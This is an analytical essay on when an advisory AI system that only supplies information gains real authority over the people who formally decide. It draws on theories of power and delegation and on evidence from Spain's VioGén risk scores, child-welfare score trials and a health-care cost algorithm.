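# When an AI that only supplies information governs in practice

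## What kinds of power can an adviser have?

An advisory system is an AI system that supplies information, scores, summaries or options but has no right to make decisions. Public bodies have used such systems for years. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, lists local-government uses such as finding sites for housing and predicting population trends for development plans. The people who read the output keep formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. But by the time they read it, the system has selected which consequences to calculate, which to show and in what order. Framing power is the influence that comes from this selection. Political scientists debated this sort of influence in the 1960s, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from that debate.

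Suppose a town council owns a disused bus depot on a hill. Plan One clears the site for 180 flats. Plan Two builds 90 and leaves half the ground open. A councillor asks an advisory system what will follow from each plan, and it produces a page listing building cost, number of homes, tax revenue over ten years and car traffic. Plan One comes out ahead on homes and revenue. The nine councillors read the page and vote seven to two for Plan One. Every figure is accurate, but the page leaves out that Plan One would send much more rainwater down to Mill Lane, where the cellars already flood. It also leaves out the option of converting the depot. The example raises the question of whether the council or the system governed.

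### The three faces of power

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, would have looked at who won before accepting the obvious answer, that the council held power because it voted. In the 1950s the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter had described American politics as controlled by a small elite, and Dahl complained that neither had examined specific cases. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, quotes the conditions Dahl set for such a claim in 1958. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group, there must be a fair sample of key decisions in which its preferences ran against other people's, and its preferences must "regularly prevail" in those decisions.

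Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) applied this approach to New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl asked who governs where nearly every adult may vote but knowledge, wealth and access to officials are unequal. He studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. For each one, he recorded who initiated the winning option, who vetoed someone else's option and whose proposal failed, and he tallied these as successes and defeats. Different people were most successful in different fields, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

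By the same tally, the depot vote was a success for seven councillors and a defeat for two, and the advisory system scores nothing because it neither proposed nor vetoed a plan. But Dahl's definition of power is wider than his tally. In his 1957 formulation, which Lukes also quotes, A's power over B is the degree to which A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. A does not need a seat on the council to do this. If the council would have chosen Plan Two without the page, the page made a difference that the tally does not count. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical model of a person who acts on AI advice, adopts this comparison almost unchanged. It defines a baseline for what the person would do by default and a compliance share, which measures how far the advice moves them from that baseline.

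Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz saw a more basic problem than the scoring. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), they observed that sociologists kept finding power concentrated while political scientists kept finding it spread out, and argued that each camp's assumptions had fixed its findings in advance. Someone who studies only open disputes will miss the disputes that never came into the open. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues nondecision-making. It works through a community's dominant values, its accepted rules and the standing of its groups, which together stop a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide.

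They borrowed the phrase "mobilization of bias" for this background pressure from E. E. Schattschneider, whose book *The Semisovereign People* (1960) argued that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others. In their example, school administrators in a small American town had real grievances but kept quiet, though nobody had ruled against them, because they knew that rural values dominated, that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. A nondecision is an outcome that comes about because an issue or option never came up for decision. Critics doubted that anyone could observe such a thing.

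In the depot case, Bachrach and Baratz would look for Mill Lane residents whose complaint about flooded cellars had never reached the council, and then for whatever had kept it out. The cause might be the page. It might equally be the council's habit of hearing only from people who turn up to meetings, in which case the page merely left out a complaint that the council was already missing.

Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, accepted this argument but thought it didn't go far enough, because Bachrach and Baratz could identify power only where someone had a grievance. If nobody on Mill Lane objects, they have to presume that everyone agrees. Lukes first argued in 1974 that A also exercises power over B by shaping what B wants, and he counted control of information as one of the everyday ways to do this. He thought the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising at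 all.

Lukes's main empirical example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally dirty and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary, a town that US Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962. The company seldom intervened. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree the pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. Because two cities are a small sample and Gary also had a strong party organisation, Crenson went on to use interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. There too, the issue tended to make little progress where industry had a reputation for power. Lukes places the study on the border between keeping matters off the agenda and shaping wants, which seems right, since it is good evidence that silence can hold back an issue but weaker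 evidence about what the people of Gary had come to want.

The shaping of wants is also the most disputed of the three faces, because it allows an observer to say that people are mistaken about their own interests. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, objected that an analyst could then accuse a class of false consciousness whenever its members disagreed with the analyst. Lukes replies that B, not A or the analyst, must identify B's interests, by choosing under conditions reasonably free of A's power. One could at least try giving the councillors a fuller account from another source and seeing whether their priorities change. The single vote would reveal very little. A researcher who follows Lukes would want several years of earlier answers, to learn whether councillors cared about ten-year tax revenue before it began appearing in the top row. Formal models do not yet capture this face of power.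 *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* represents advice that changes a choice and advice that reduces what a person can still guarantee for themselves, but leaves the shaping of wants to future work.

### Agenda-setting, framing and omission

Agenda-setting has two meanings, and an advisory system can do both things. In political science, it means control over which issues or options come up for decision. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and the depot vote shows how it can decide an outcome. If five of the nine councillors would rather convert the depot than build either plan, Plan One still wins seven to two when only the two plans are on the ballot, but it would lose five to four against conversion, without any councillor changing their preferences. In the scene, the council drew up the list itself and the system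 only failed to add to it. This is weaker control than a chairman has when he strikes an item from the order paper, but in both cases the council doesn't vote on the missing option.

The other meaning comes from research on the news. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, studied the 1968 US presidential campaign in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They argued that readers learn about an issue from a news story, and learn how much importance to attach to it from the amount of information in the story and its position. Most later comparisons between the news media's ranking of issues and the public's ranking have found correlations of +0.5 or better. Such a correlation could arise because editors lead their readers or because they follow them, so it doesn't show who influences whom. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the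 field widened from studying the prominence of whole issues to studying the prominence of particular attributes of an issue or a candidate.

One effect can occur without the other. A council may have a complete list of options and still give one consequence far too much weight because it was presented first. From here on, "agenda-setting" has its political meaning, and "salience" means the prominence that media researchers measure.

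The media research on attributes comes close to framing. *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, from Willamette University, reproduces Robert Entman's 1993 definition of framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. This definition combines two operations that are better separated here. Framing is how an answer describes a thing. For example, an answer may say that Plan One will "add 200 car journeys a day" or "raise traffic by two per cent", and both can be true. Omission is leaving the thing out altogether.

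Wording and omission are worth separating because omission is harder for a councillor to challenge. She can see, dispute and reword a line about traffic that she dislikes, but she has no reason to notice that a line about rainwater was left out unless she knows Mill Lane. Framing power, despite its name, covers both wording and omission.

### Calculation, display and omission

An adviser can exercise framing power at three stages of an answer. Each stage roughly corresponds to one of the faces of power.

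Calculation is the choice of which consequences get a figure, by what measure and over what period. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that authority begins here, before any final decision, because an AI system helps to settle which question people are answering. It may, for example, replace a person's need with a forecast of spending, their merit with a number and a risk with a percentage. The depot page represented the good of the town as four quantities, one of them calculated over ten years. Calculating it over fifteen might have favoured the other plan. This kind of power most resembles Lukes's shaping of wants and beliefs, since the calculation affects what the councillors take the question to be. The match is loose because one page of figures hardly changes what anyone values. Years of repeated use might, but a single case cannot show that.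 Calculation also affects the agenda, since a consequence without a number starts at a disadvantage in a debate conducted in numbers.

Display covers the order, prominence, units and level of detail of whatever the system has calculated. In this case, revenue is in the top row and traffic is at the bottom. This most closely matches Dahl's face of power, which is winning open disputes. Both plans are on the table, councillors disagree about them in public, and the layout gives one side better material. But Dahl's winners want something, and the system may have no stake in Plan One, in which case only the seven councillors have clearly won. Display can also lead to exclusion. Crenson argued that campaigners who promote one item on a political agenda may drive others away. A council with forty minutes for the depot has the same problem on a smaller scale, because discussing the top row leaves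 less time for the rest.

Omission means the system never calculated a relevant consequence or option, or calculated it and did not show it. It is therefore less a later step than whatever calculation and display leave out. It still needs its own name because the two kinds of omission have different remedies. If the system made a rainwater estimate but did not show it, somebody can demand to see it. If nobody made the estimate, someone who already suspects that it matters has to commission it.

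Bachrach and Baratz's nondecision is the obvious parallel to omission and the closest fit of the three, but the match is imperfect. Their cases involve a bias that serves some group's interest, and they look for a grievance on the other side. They did allow that a group can create barriers to debate unconsciously, but the rainwater line may be missing simply because nobody asked for it, to nobody's advantage. The barrier is also weaker than the ones they had in mind. A town's tradition of unanimity constrains everyone in it all the time, while any councillor who knows about the cellars can get round the page by mentioning them.

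### When an adviser governs

A sceptic can accept all of this and still be unconvinced. Before the page arrived, the councillors had their hunches and perhaps a memo from the planning officer, and the page added four accurate comparisons. Information usually widens choice, and a council that knows the revenue from each plan can do more with its vote than one that is guessing. Every adviser also has to select, because a block of flats has endless consequences and a page that listed them all would help nobody. The planning officer selected for years, and nobody said that she governed the town.

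The older theorists give the sceptic some support. Bachrach and Baratz use the word power only when B complies because A threatens to take away something B values, and an advisory system threatens no one. In their terms, it can have influence if it changes B's course without a threat. It can have authority if B follows the advice because he sees it as reasonable and capable of "reasoned elaboration". It can also manipulate B if he does not recognise the source or nature of what is causing him to act. Lukes answers "both yes and no" to whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because A causes B to think something new but B accepts A's reasons for himself. He also limits power to cases where interests conflict, and calls the rest influence.

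The sceptic is right about most advice, but the appeal to reasons is the weak part of the argument. Bachrach and Baratz describe a "false" authority, which arises when a listener wrongly believes that a message could be backed by reasoning. A page of tidy figures makes that belief more likely. If the councillors rely on the figures when they vote, and never ask how the system arrived at them or why it chose those four, it is doubtful that they were rationally persuaded.

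*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes much further, holding that AI systems in effect function as decision-makers because they structure the choices of people and institutions, even where humans formally keep final authority. This is too hasty as a general claim, because people can still depart from that structure, and how often they do is an empirical question. Two more conditions would have to be met before an adviser could be called a de facto governor.

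An adviser has one kind of power when its selection of information regularly settles outcomes. This means that over a fair run of decisions, a different but equally accurate selection would have led to different results. The wording adapts Dahl's phrase about preferences that regularly prevail. The acceptance rate, the share of cases in which the human decision-maker keeps the system's output unchanged, cannot establish this power by itself. A council may keep the output because it is good, or because the system produces whatever the council already favours. Bachrach and Baratz, borrowing from the political scientist Carl Friedrich, call the general problem the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like will see them all pass, but this does not give the president power over Congress.

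Lukes adds the complication that causes can overlap. If party discipline would have delivered Plan One anyway, the page may have been enough to produce the vote and still have made no difference to it. Every claim of power therefore rests on a counterfactual, an account of what people would otherwise have done, and that account needs support.

The other condition is that those bound by the outcome, including the residents of Mill Lane as well as the councillors, cannot easily check or replace the adviser. To check it, they need what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says anyone approving an AI system's actions needs: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. The paper adds that routine approval without these offers limited protection. To replace the adviser, the council needs a second source that it can afford and can consult before the deadline. Without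 this condition, the test would count far too many advisers as governing. The weather forecast regularly settles whether the town holds its summer fair, but the forecaster governs nobody, in part because anyone can consult another forecast or look outside.

Some political philosophers would find the test too demanding. In the republican tradition associated with Philip Pettit, the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's life is enough for domination, even if no one uses it. An adviser that no one could check would then dominate people before it had settled a single decision. That worry is reasonable and supports installing checks early, but capacity alone seems too broad a definition of governing, since it would include systems whose output everyone ignores. Neither of the test's conditions has a natural threshold. The theory doesn't specify how many votes count as "regularly", and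 what counts as "easily" differs between a city with its own engineers and a parish.

The depot vote, as described, does not show the AI governing in practice. One decision cannot establish a regular pattern, and any councillor could have telephoned a drainage engineer that afternoon. The answer would be different if the council had relied on the same system for all its planning decisions for several years, no longer employed an engineer, never showed residents the page, and voted in line with whatever the page included. The seven councillors who voted for Plan One would still hold the formal authority, but it would be hard to argue that they were governing Mill Lane.

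## When does the person with the right to decide stop deciding?

The seven councillors who voted for Plan One could have ignored the page. People who have the right to overrule an adviser often don't use it. In the best-known economic explanation, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) show that this can be sensible, and that it depends mostly on who knows what. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

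### Why an official approves what she cannot check

In their model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent works for her. At most one of several possible projects will go ahead. The projects look identical to both people at first, and each person would suffer badly from at least one of them. Someone who knows nothing about the projects would therefore rather do nothing than pick one at random.

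The principal and the agent investigate separately, and each learns either everything about the payoffs or nothing. The agent then reports to the principal a subset, "of his choice", of the payoffs he has learned. The model therefore allows selective disclosure, where the agent reports only true information but chooses which of it to report, though the main result does not need this. The principal then picks a project or declines them all.

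If the person with the right to decide has learned the payoffs herself, she picks her favourite option and can ignore the agent. If only the agent has learned them, he proposes his own favourite, which she knows may not be hers. On average his proposal still benefits her, whereas doing nothing gains her nothing and picking another option blindly risks disaster. So she approves it and keeps her formal authority, but the agent has made the choice.

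Her expected payoff is

*u* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

Here *B* is what she gains from her own preferred project. *E* is the probability that she learns the payoffs, and *e* is the probability that the agent does. The congruence parameter *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of *B* she can expect when the agent's favourite goes ahead. At *α* = 1, his choice is as good for her as her own. The last term, *g*(*E*), is what she gives up to learn the payoffs, which rises more and more steeply as *E* approaches 1.

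Suppose the town's planning officer has a year to decide what to do with 100 small council sites, with an advisory system to help. Let *B* be 100 for each site, *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.6. She understands 20 sites well enough to choose for herself. For 72 of the other 80, she approves the system's proposal. Neither she nor the system has a proposal for the last 8, so nothing happens there. Before the cost of learning, her average payoff per site is 20 + 43.2 = 63.2. With the same effort and no system, it would be 20. The system more than triples her payoff, but she chooses only 20 of the 92 projects that go ahead.

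In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and *α* is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. On that reading, she would have chosen about 43 of the 72 proposals she approved if she had full knowledge, but she cannot tell them apart from the roughly 29 she would not have chosen.

The comparison with 20 slightly overstates the adviser's benefit, because without an adviser she would have studied harder. Aghion and Tirole's principal keeps learning until the marginal cost equals (1 − *αe*)*B*. In the example this is 46 with the adviser and 100 without, so the adviser more than halves her return from finding things out herself. She will check less the better the adviser is and the closer its choices are to hers. A council that stops employing a drainage engineer once the software seems reliable is responding to the same incentive.

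An uninformed principal isn't always helpless, however. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the serious options would leave her worse off than doing nothing, and where the agent can prove what he reports. She can then withhold approval until he has ruled that option out. The equivalent for the depot would be a standing rule that no plan goes to a vote without a flood estimate, though the principal would still have to know to ask about floods.

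### Overload, urgency and several superiors

Overload is one condition under which the model predicts that real authority will drift towards the adviser. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, learns less about any one proposal and endorses more projects that do not suit her. An office that buys an advisory system can easily overload its own officials, since software can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them. If managers give each official more cases because the system is fast, *E* falls even though the system has not changed.

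Urgency can also reduce checking. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal decides how long to investigate while the project loses value. The shorter the horizon, the sooner she stops, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves without checking. If an office's AI system answers in seconds, the official's check accounts for nearly all of the delay, so there is little else a manager in a hurry could cut.

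Having several principals has a less predictable effect. When they all benefit from a good decision, each is tempted to leave the checking to the others, which strengthens the agent. Aghion and Tirole find that having several principals can instead weaken the agent if deep checking takes one person so much effort that several shallow checks find more. When the principals disagree, one of them may investigate harder or use a veto, or the agent may play them off against each other. In practice, the influence of an AI score that passes from a police officer to a prosecutor and then to a judge depends on whether each of them looks at the case afresh or treats the previous person's acceptance as the check.

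In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who loses control gains initiative from the agent, because an agent who expects to be overruled makes less effort to find good projects. They conclude that a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, since subordinates show more initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere. This benefit does not carry over to an advisory system, which does the same calculation however often people overrule it. Unless the system's supplier works harder in response to trust, an office that stops checking loses control without gaining initiative.

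### VioGén

Spain has been running something close to a test of this model since July 2007. VioGén, an interior ministry system that covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, estimates the risk that a woman who reports a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. It is a simple advisory system that uses a weighted questionnaire and no machine learning, but the officer who reads its score is in much the same position as the planning officer above.

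*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, describes the version then in use. The officer marked 35 risk indicators as present or not present, including the use of weapons, signs of extreme jealousy, suicide threats by the aggressor and whether the woman had said she meant to leave him. A formula added up the indicators' weights and placed the total in one of five bands, from "unappreciated" risk to "extreme". The officer could raise the result but not lower it. For an earlier version of the form, the designers had set the boundaries between bands partly so that the number of women in each would suit the resources available to protect them.

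A woman's protection depends on her band. A 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, reported that women with higher scores got police patrols near their homes, access to a shelter and monitoring of the aggressor's movements, with round-the-clock surveillance in extreme cases. Women with low scores mainly got follow-up calls.

Officers almost always left the score unchanged. Eticas gives an acceptance rate of 95 per cent, and officials gave the New York Times about the same figure in 2024. But Eticas took its figure from a study published in 2014, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a study from that year. Either police practice barely changed in a decade or the officials were repeating an old statistic.

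The conditions in the model were present. A police union told the New York Times that in some places a single officer was responsible for more than 100 victims, and a commander in Seville said that about 20 new cases arrived there every day. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. That finding is better evidence of deference than the 95 per cent figure. If officers kept the scores because they agreed with them on the merits, they should not have agreed more often when they were busier, unless the cases had also changed.

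The score also influenced a court. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her. The judge was supposed to check the police assessment, but used its score as a reason to agree with it.

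The New York Times also examined a judicial agency's reports on 98 women killed by partners or former partners after an assessment. VioGén had scored 55 of them as negligible or low risk. (*AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026), a legal critique of the system, gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed since 2007 after any VioGén assessment, and the ministry declined to release their scores.) The ministry replied that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, that a different partner had committed others, and that homicide is too rare to predict well. It said that about 0.03 per cent of reported victims had been killed after an assessment.

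The 55 deaths should be compared with the share of all cases that were in the low bands. By Eticas's figures, the two lowest bands held between 87 and 94 per cent of active cases from 2015 to 2021, but only 56 per cent of the women in the judicial review. Women in the higher bands were therefore killed at a markedly higher rate, even with more protection, so the score did carry information about risk. AlgorithmWatch reports a published area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, of between 0.658 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the women in the review were nonetheless in the low bands, because those bands held so many of the cases. The review cannot establish whether officers would have done better on their own, or how many of them privately doubted a low score and let it stand.

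The more favourable statistics are also inconclusive. The government says repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent since 2007, but Spain also changed its laws and policing over those years, and no comparable group of women went without VioGén. Eticas notes that creating such a group would be illegal and unethical.

The ministry overhauled the system in 2025. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from the ministry's security secretariat, has governed the new version, VioGén-2, since 30 June of that year. It abolishes the lowest risk band, leaving low, medium, high and extreme, and requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the most important indicators in her case. Police must also enter more information about each victim, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*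 (2025), another New York Times report. It reports more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, before the change, with about 85 per cent at little risk. In April 2026, the ministry awarded a contract to review and improve the instruments again, according to Ground News' *The new VioGén-2 system will improve risk assessment in gender-based violence* (2026). The 95 per cent acceptance rate comes from the old system and may not hold for the new one.

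Under the order, the final decision is the officer's, whether or not he agrees with the system. Yet he may only raise the result, and only because of signs that the form does not capture. Each level also sets a minimum of protective measures that the police must apply at once, though officers may add more. On paper, then, the officer has much less discretion than the word "advice" suggests, and much of the real authority lies with whoever at the ministry sets the weights, the boundaries and the list of measures. The European Union's highest court took a related view in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treats a credit score as itself a decision where a lender draws strongly on it.

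The one-way rule is defensible because it prevents a careless officer from lowering a woman's risk level. It also means that, once VioGén has assigned a level, the system errs by design towards more protection. The dangerous mistakes are scores that start too low and that nobody raises.

### What a 95 per cent acceptance rate can hide

Sanz Gallardo argues that VioGén's recommendations often become "concealed decisions". The score comes first and anchors how an officer interprets the woman's account. Accepting it is also the easiest course, because a set of police measures is already attached to it. The argument is plausible, and the workload evidence supports it, but it relies heavily on the 95 per cent figure, which is not enough on its own.

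Aghion and Tirole's model can be used to see why. In its simplest version, the principal rejects a proposal only if she has learned the payoffs and prefers something else. The acceptance rate is therefore 1 − *E*(1 − *α*). For the planning officer it is 92 per cent, although she is approving four proposals in five without knowing enough to judge them. Three very different offices would all report 95 per cent:

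| Cases the official understands for herself (*E*) | Chance that the adviser's choice is also hers (*α*) | Acceptance rate | Proposals she approves blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% | None |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| 12.5% | 60% | 95% | 87.5% |

Counting how often the officials change the output would not distinguish the one in the top row from the one in the bottom row. The top-row official decides everything and happens to agree with a good adviser, while the bottom-row official has handed over most of her job to an adviser that would often have chosen differently from her.

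VioGén's rules make the count of changed scores even harder to interpret. An officer who thinks a score is too high can add a comment saying so but cannot lower it, so he is counted as having accepted it. Officers can also influence the score without overruling it, because they fill in the form. The 2025 order lets them complete it as many times as necessary within 72 hours, before the final version goes to the court. The stated purpose, which is a good one, is to replace "not known" answers with real ones. But an officer who believed that a woman was in danger could also reconsider the doubtful indicators until the score rose, and the statistics would still record the result as unaltered.

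The score depends heavily on the woman's answers. A woman named Luz told the New York Times that she had repeatedly received low scores because fear and shame kept her from telling the police everything. After she began working with a lawyer who specialised in such cases, her score rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the process, and over 80 per cent described problems with the questionnaire, such as having to answer it while in shock. All of them came from one foundation's network, so the percentage may not hold across Spain. Even so, some of the power in this system lies in the interview, before there is any score to accept.

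Aghion and Tirole, who were also wary of counting overrulings, suggest looking at whom the decisions benefit and asking people who really decides. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, proposes that people state their own decision before they see the system's. This would be a simple improvement, because a record of both judgements would show whether an officer agreed with the system or gave way to it, but it would also slow down a police station already short of time. The other approach is to withhold the score from some cases at random and see what officials do without it.

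### Trials with and without the score

Such trials are rare. Eiermann et al. (2026) note in *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* that researchers have struggled to study how human expertise and machine-made scores combine in a single decision. The best evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where officials must decide quickly which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

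*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports, and investigated roughly 30 per cent of them. The advisory system gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It drew mostly on the family's past contact with child protection, nearly all of which the workers could already look up, and did not use the new allegation. Grimon and Mills randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see.

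The workers did not have to consult the score and no manager monitored whether they did, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, but the teams chose different children to investigate. Children in the group with scores later had 29 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, a fall of 0.06 per child from an average of 0.21. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 6 to 51 per cent. It is also based only on the 3,431 children referred in the first year. Grimon and Mills had not specified that restriction in advance, but they report similar results for the full sample.

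The teams' notes suggest that, with the family's history already summarized in the score, they paid more attention to what the score left out: the new allegation, the other children in the report and which adult had custody. They did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Among the children they chose not to investigate, those with scores came to less harm than those without, so the teams had become better at choosing whom to investigate. An acceptance rate would have shown almost none of this. The score had a large effect on outcomes by changing what the workers looked at, but they kept control of the decision.

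Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had let the algorithm decide alone. The teams with scores did at least as well as the best-case estimate for the algorithm, though the comparison is too imprecise to show a clear advantage. Requiring the teams to investigate every child above some score would probably not have helped, because the workers were already good at identifying high-scoring children who would come to little harm.

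In a newer trial, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a more direct influence. They studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the risk score moved decisions towards it, with more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and little change for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which suggests the children benefited, and the trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

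These results count against the view that every gain in an adviser's influence is a loss to the public. They match the worked example when *α* is high, where the adviser settles more of the outcomes and the person in charge gets more of what she wanted. They also partly supply the counterfactual missing from Spain's figures, because a trial of this kind measures what difference the score makes. It doesn't show whether an official who changed her mind was persuaded or merely deferred, although the Colorado notes help with that. Both trials compared only a score with no score. Testing a charge of framing power would require comparing two equally accurate scores built on different choices of what to predict, which neither trial did.

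### When officials overrule the system

Installing an advisory system does not by itself transfer control to it, because the people it advises may not use it. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) cites a review of decision-support systems in clinics, which found that practitioners used them in only 34.2 per cent of the events where they could have. In the other two-thirds, the system had no real authority, however good its output was. This figure is not comparable with VioGén's 95 per cent, because it measures whether people consult a system, while VioGén's measures whether they keep its answer.

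Whether overruling an algorithm helps depends on what the human knows. Grimon and Mills cite research in which experts partly made up for algorithmic errors, and bail decisions in which judges could consider a defendant's mental health, addictions and finances, which the algorithm could not. They also cite evidence that judges sometimes overrule risk scores in ways that are less lenient towards Black defendants, and that participants in online experiments showed similar patterns by race and income. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call a related habit "selective adherence": following an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype. An official who does this may appear independent because their overall acceptance rate is moderate.

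In Colorado, the score seems to have countered this kind of bias. Workers who could see it investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, without a measurable increase in harm. The workers also avoided some disparities for Hispanic and low-income children that the algorithm alone would have produced. The finding about Black children rests on a small group, less than 4 per cent of the sample.

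There is less evidence from courtrooms. Grimon and Mills mention a randomised trial of algorithm support for judges by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, but it followed a single judge, who is a poor guide to judges in general. Meyer also reports a fairly consistent finding that a person using a decision aid does no better than the better of the two would alone. Experts gain little from the aid, and less knowledgeable users can do worse with it than the system would without them. If that is the usual pattern, the Colorado result is an exception and needs explaining.

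Part of the explanation may be that the Colorado workers had helped design the tool and knew what it included and excluded. They knew, for instance, that a child with no history could have a low score and still be the subject of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required them to investigate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this knowledge raises *E* with little extra effort, because it tells an official which cases deserve her limited time. Spanish officers have a guide to interpreting the indicators, but the psychologist in charge of VioGén declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula, and the government has refused to open the algorithm to outside audit. An officer who is short of time can see that a score is low, but is much less likely to work out whether the reason applies to the woman in front of him.

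## How does the choice of what to calculate steer a decision?

The Colorado score predicted foster care within two years. If the county had used a score that predicted hospital injuries, or one that looked only six months ahead, some families would have ranked differently. Before any forecast exists, somebody has to choose the outcome to predict (the target), the people whose gains and losses count, how far ahead to look (the horizon), the situation to compare against (the baseline) and which effects get a number. Even if an advisory system then does all its arithmetic correctly, these choices can make one option look better than another.

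### A flood wall or relocation

Suppose a river town must choose between building a flood wall and moving its most exposed streets to higher ground. The figures are invented and in millions. The wall costs 40 and prevents 90 of flood damage, but it destroys riverside habitat worth 30 and causes 25 of flood damage in a village downstream. Relocation costs 60 and prevents 95 of flood damage. It also disrupts a community, at a cost of 15, and restores habitat worth 10.

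Every figure is accurate, but the ranking depends on what the analysis covers. If it covers only cost and avoided damage, the wall scores 50 and relocation 35. If it also covers habitat, relocation leads 45 to 20. When everything is counted, relocation scores 30 and the wall −5, so the town would do better to build nothing than to build the wall.

| Effects counted besides cost and avoided damage | Wall | Relocation |
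|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 |
| Community disruption | 50 | 20 |
| Downstream flooding | 25 | 35 |
| Downstream flooding and community disruption | 25 | 20 |
| Habitat | 20 | 45 |
| Habitat and community disruption | 20 | 30 |
| Habitat and downstream flooding | −5 | 45 |
| All three | −5 | 30 |

The wall ranks first in three of the eight rows, and including more effects does not always make the ranking more reliable. If an analyst counted only cost and damage, the wall would rank first. Adding downstream flooding would put relocation first, adding community disruption would put the wall first again, and adding habitat would return relocation to first place. The analyst could stop at any of these points and still defend every number.

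The downstream village probably belongs to a different council. If the town pays for the analysis and asks only about effects on its own residents, the results will leave out the 25, even though nobody has decided that the village doesn't matter.

The time horizon and the baseline can determine whether the town does anything. Suppose the analysis covers only cost and damage, and the avoided damage builds up evenly over 50 years. If the analysis stops after 20 years, the wall loses 4 and relocation loses 22. If it covers all 50 years, the result still depends on the baseline. The river authority may already have been planning to repair an old embankment, which would prevent 50 of the damage. With that repair in the baseline, the wall prevents only 40 more and breaks even, while relocation loses 15.

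### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known real case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. It linked the 2013–2015 scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received background information and considered whether the patient would benefit.

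The software predicted the cost of each patient's care. Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Yet Obermeyer and colleagues had found that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025).

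Cost measured illness differently in the two groups. Black patients in the sample had 58 per cent more active illnesses than White patients on average, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Because they had less access to care, an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

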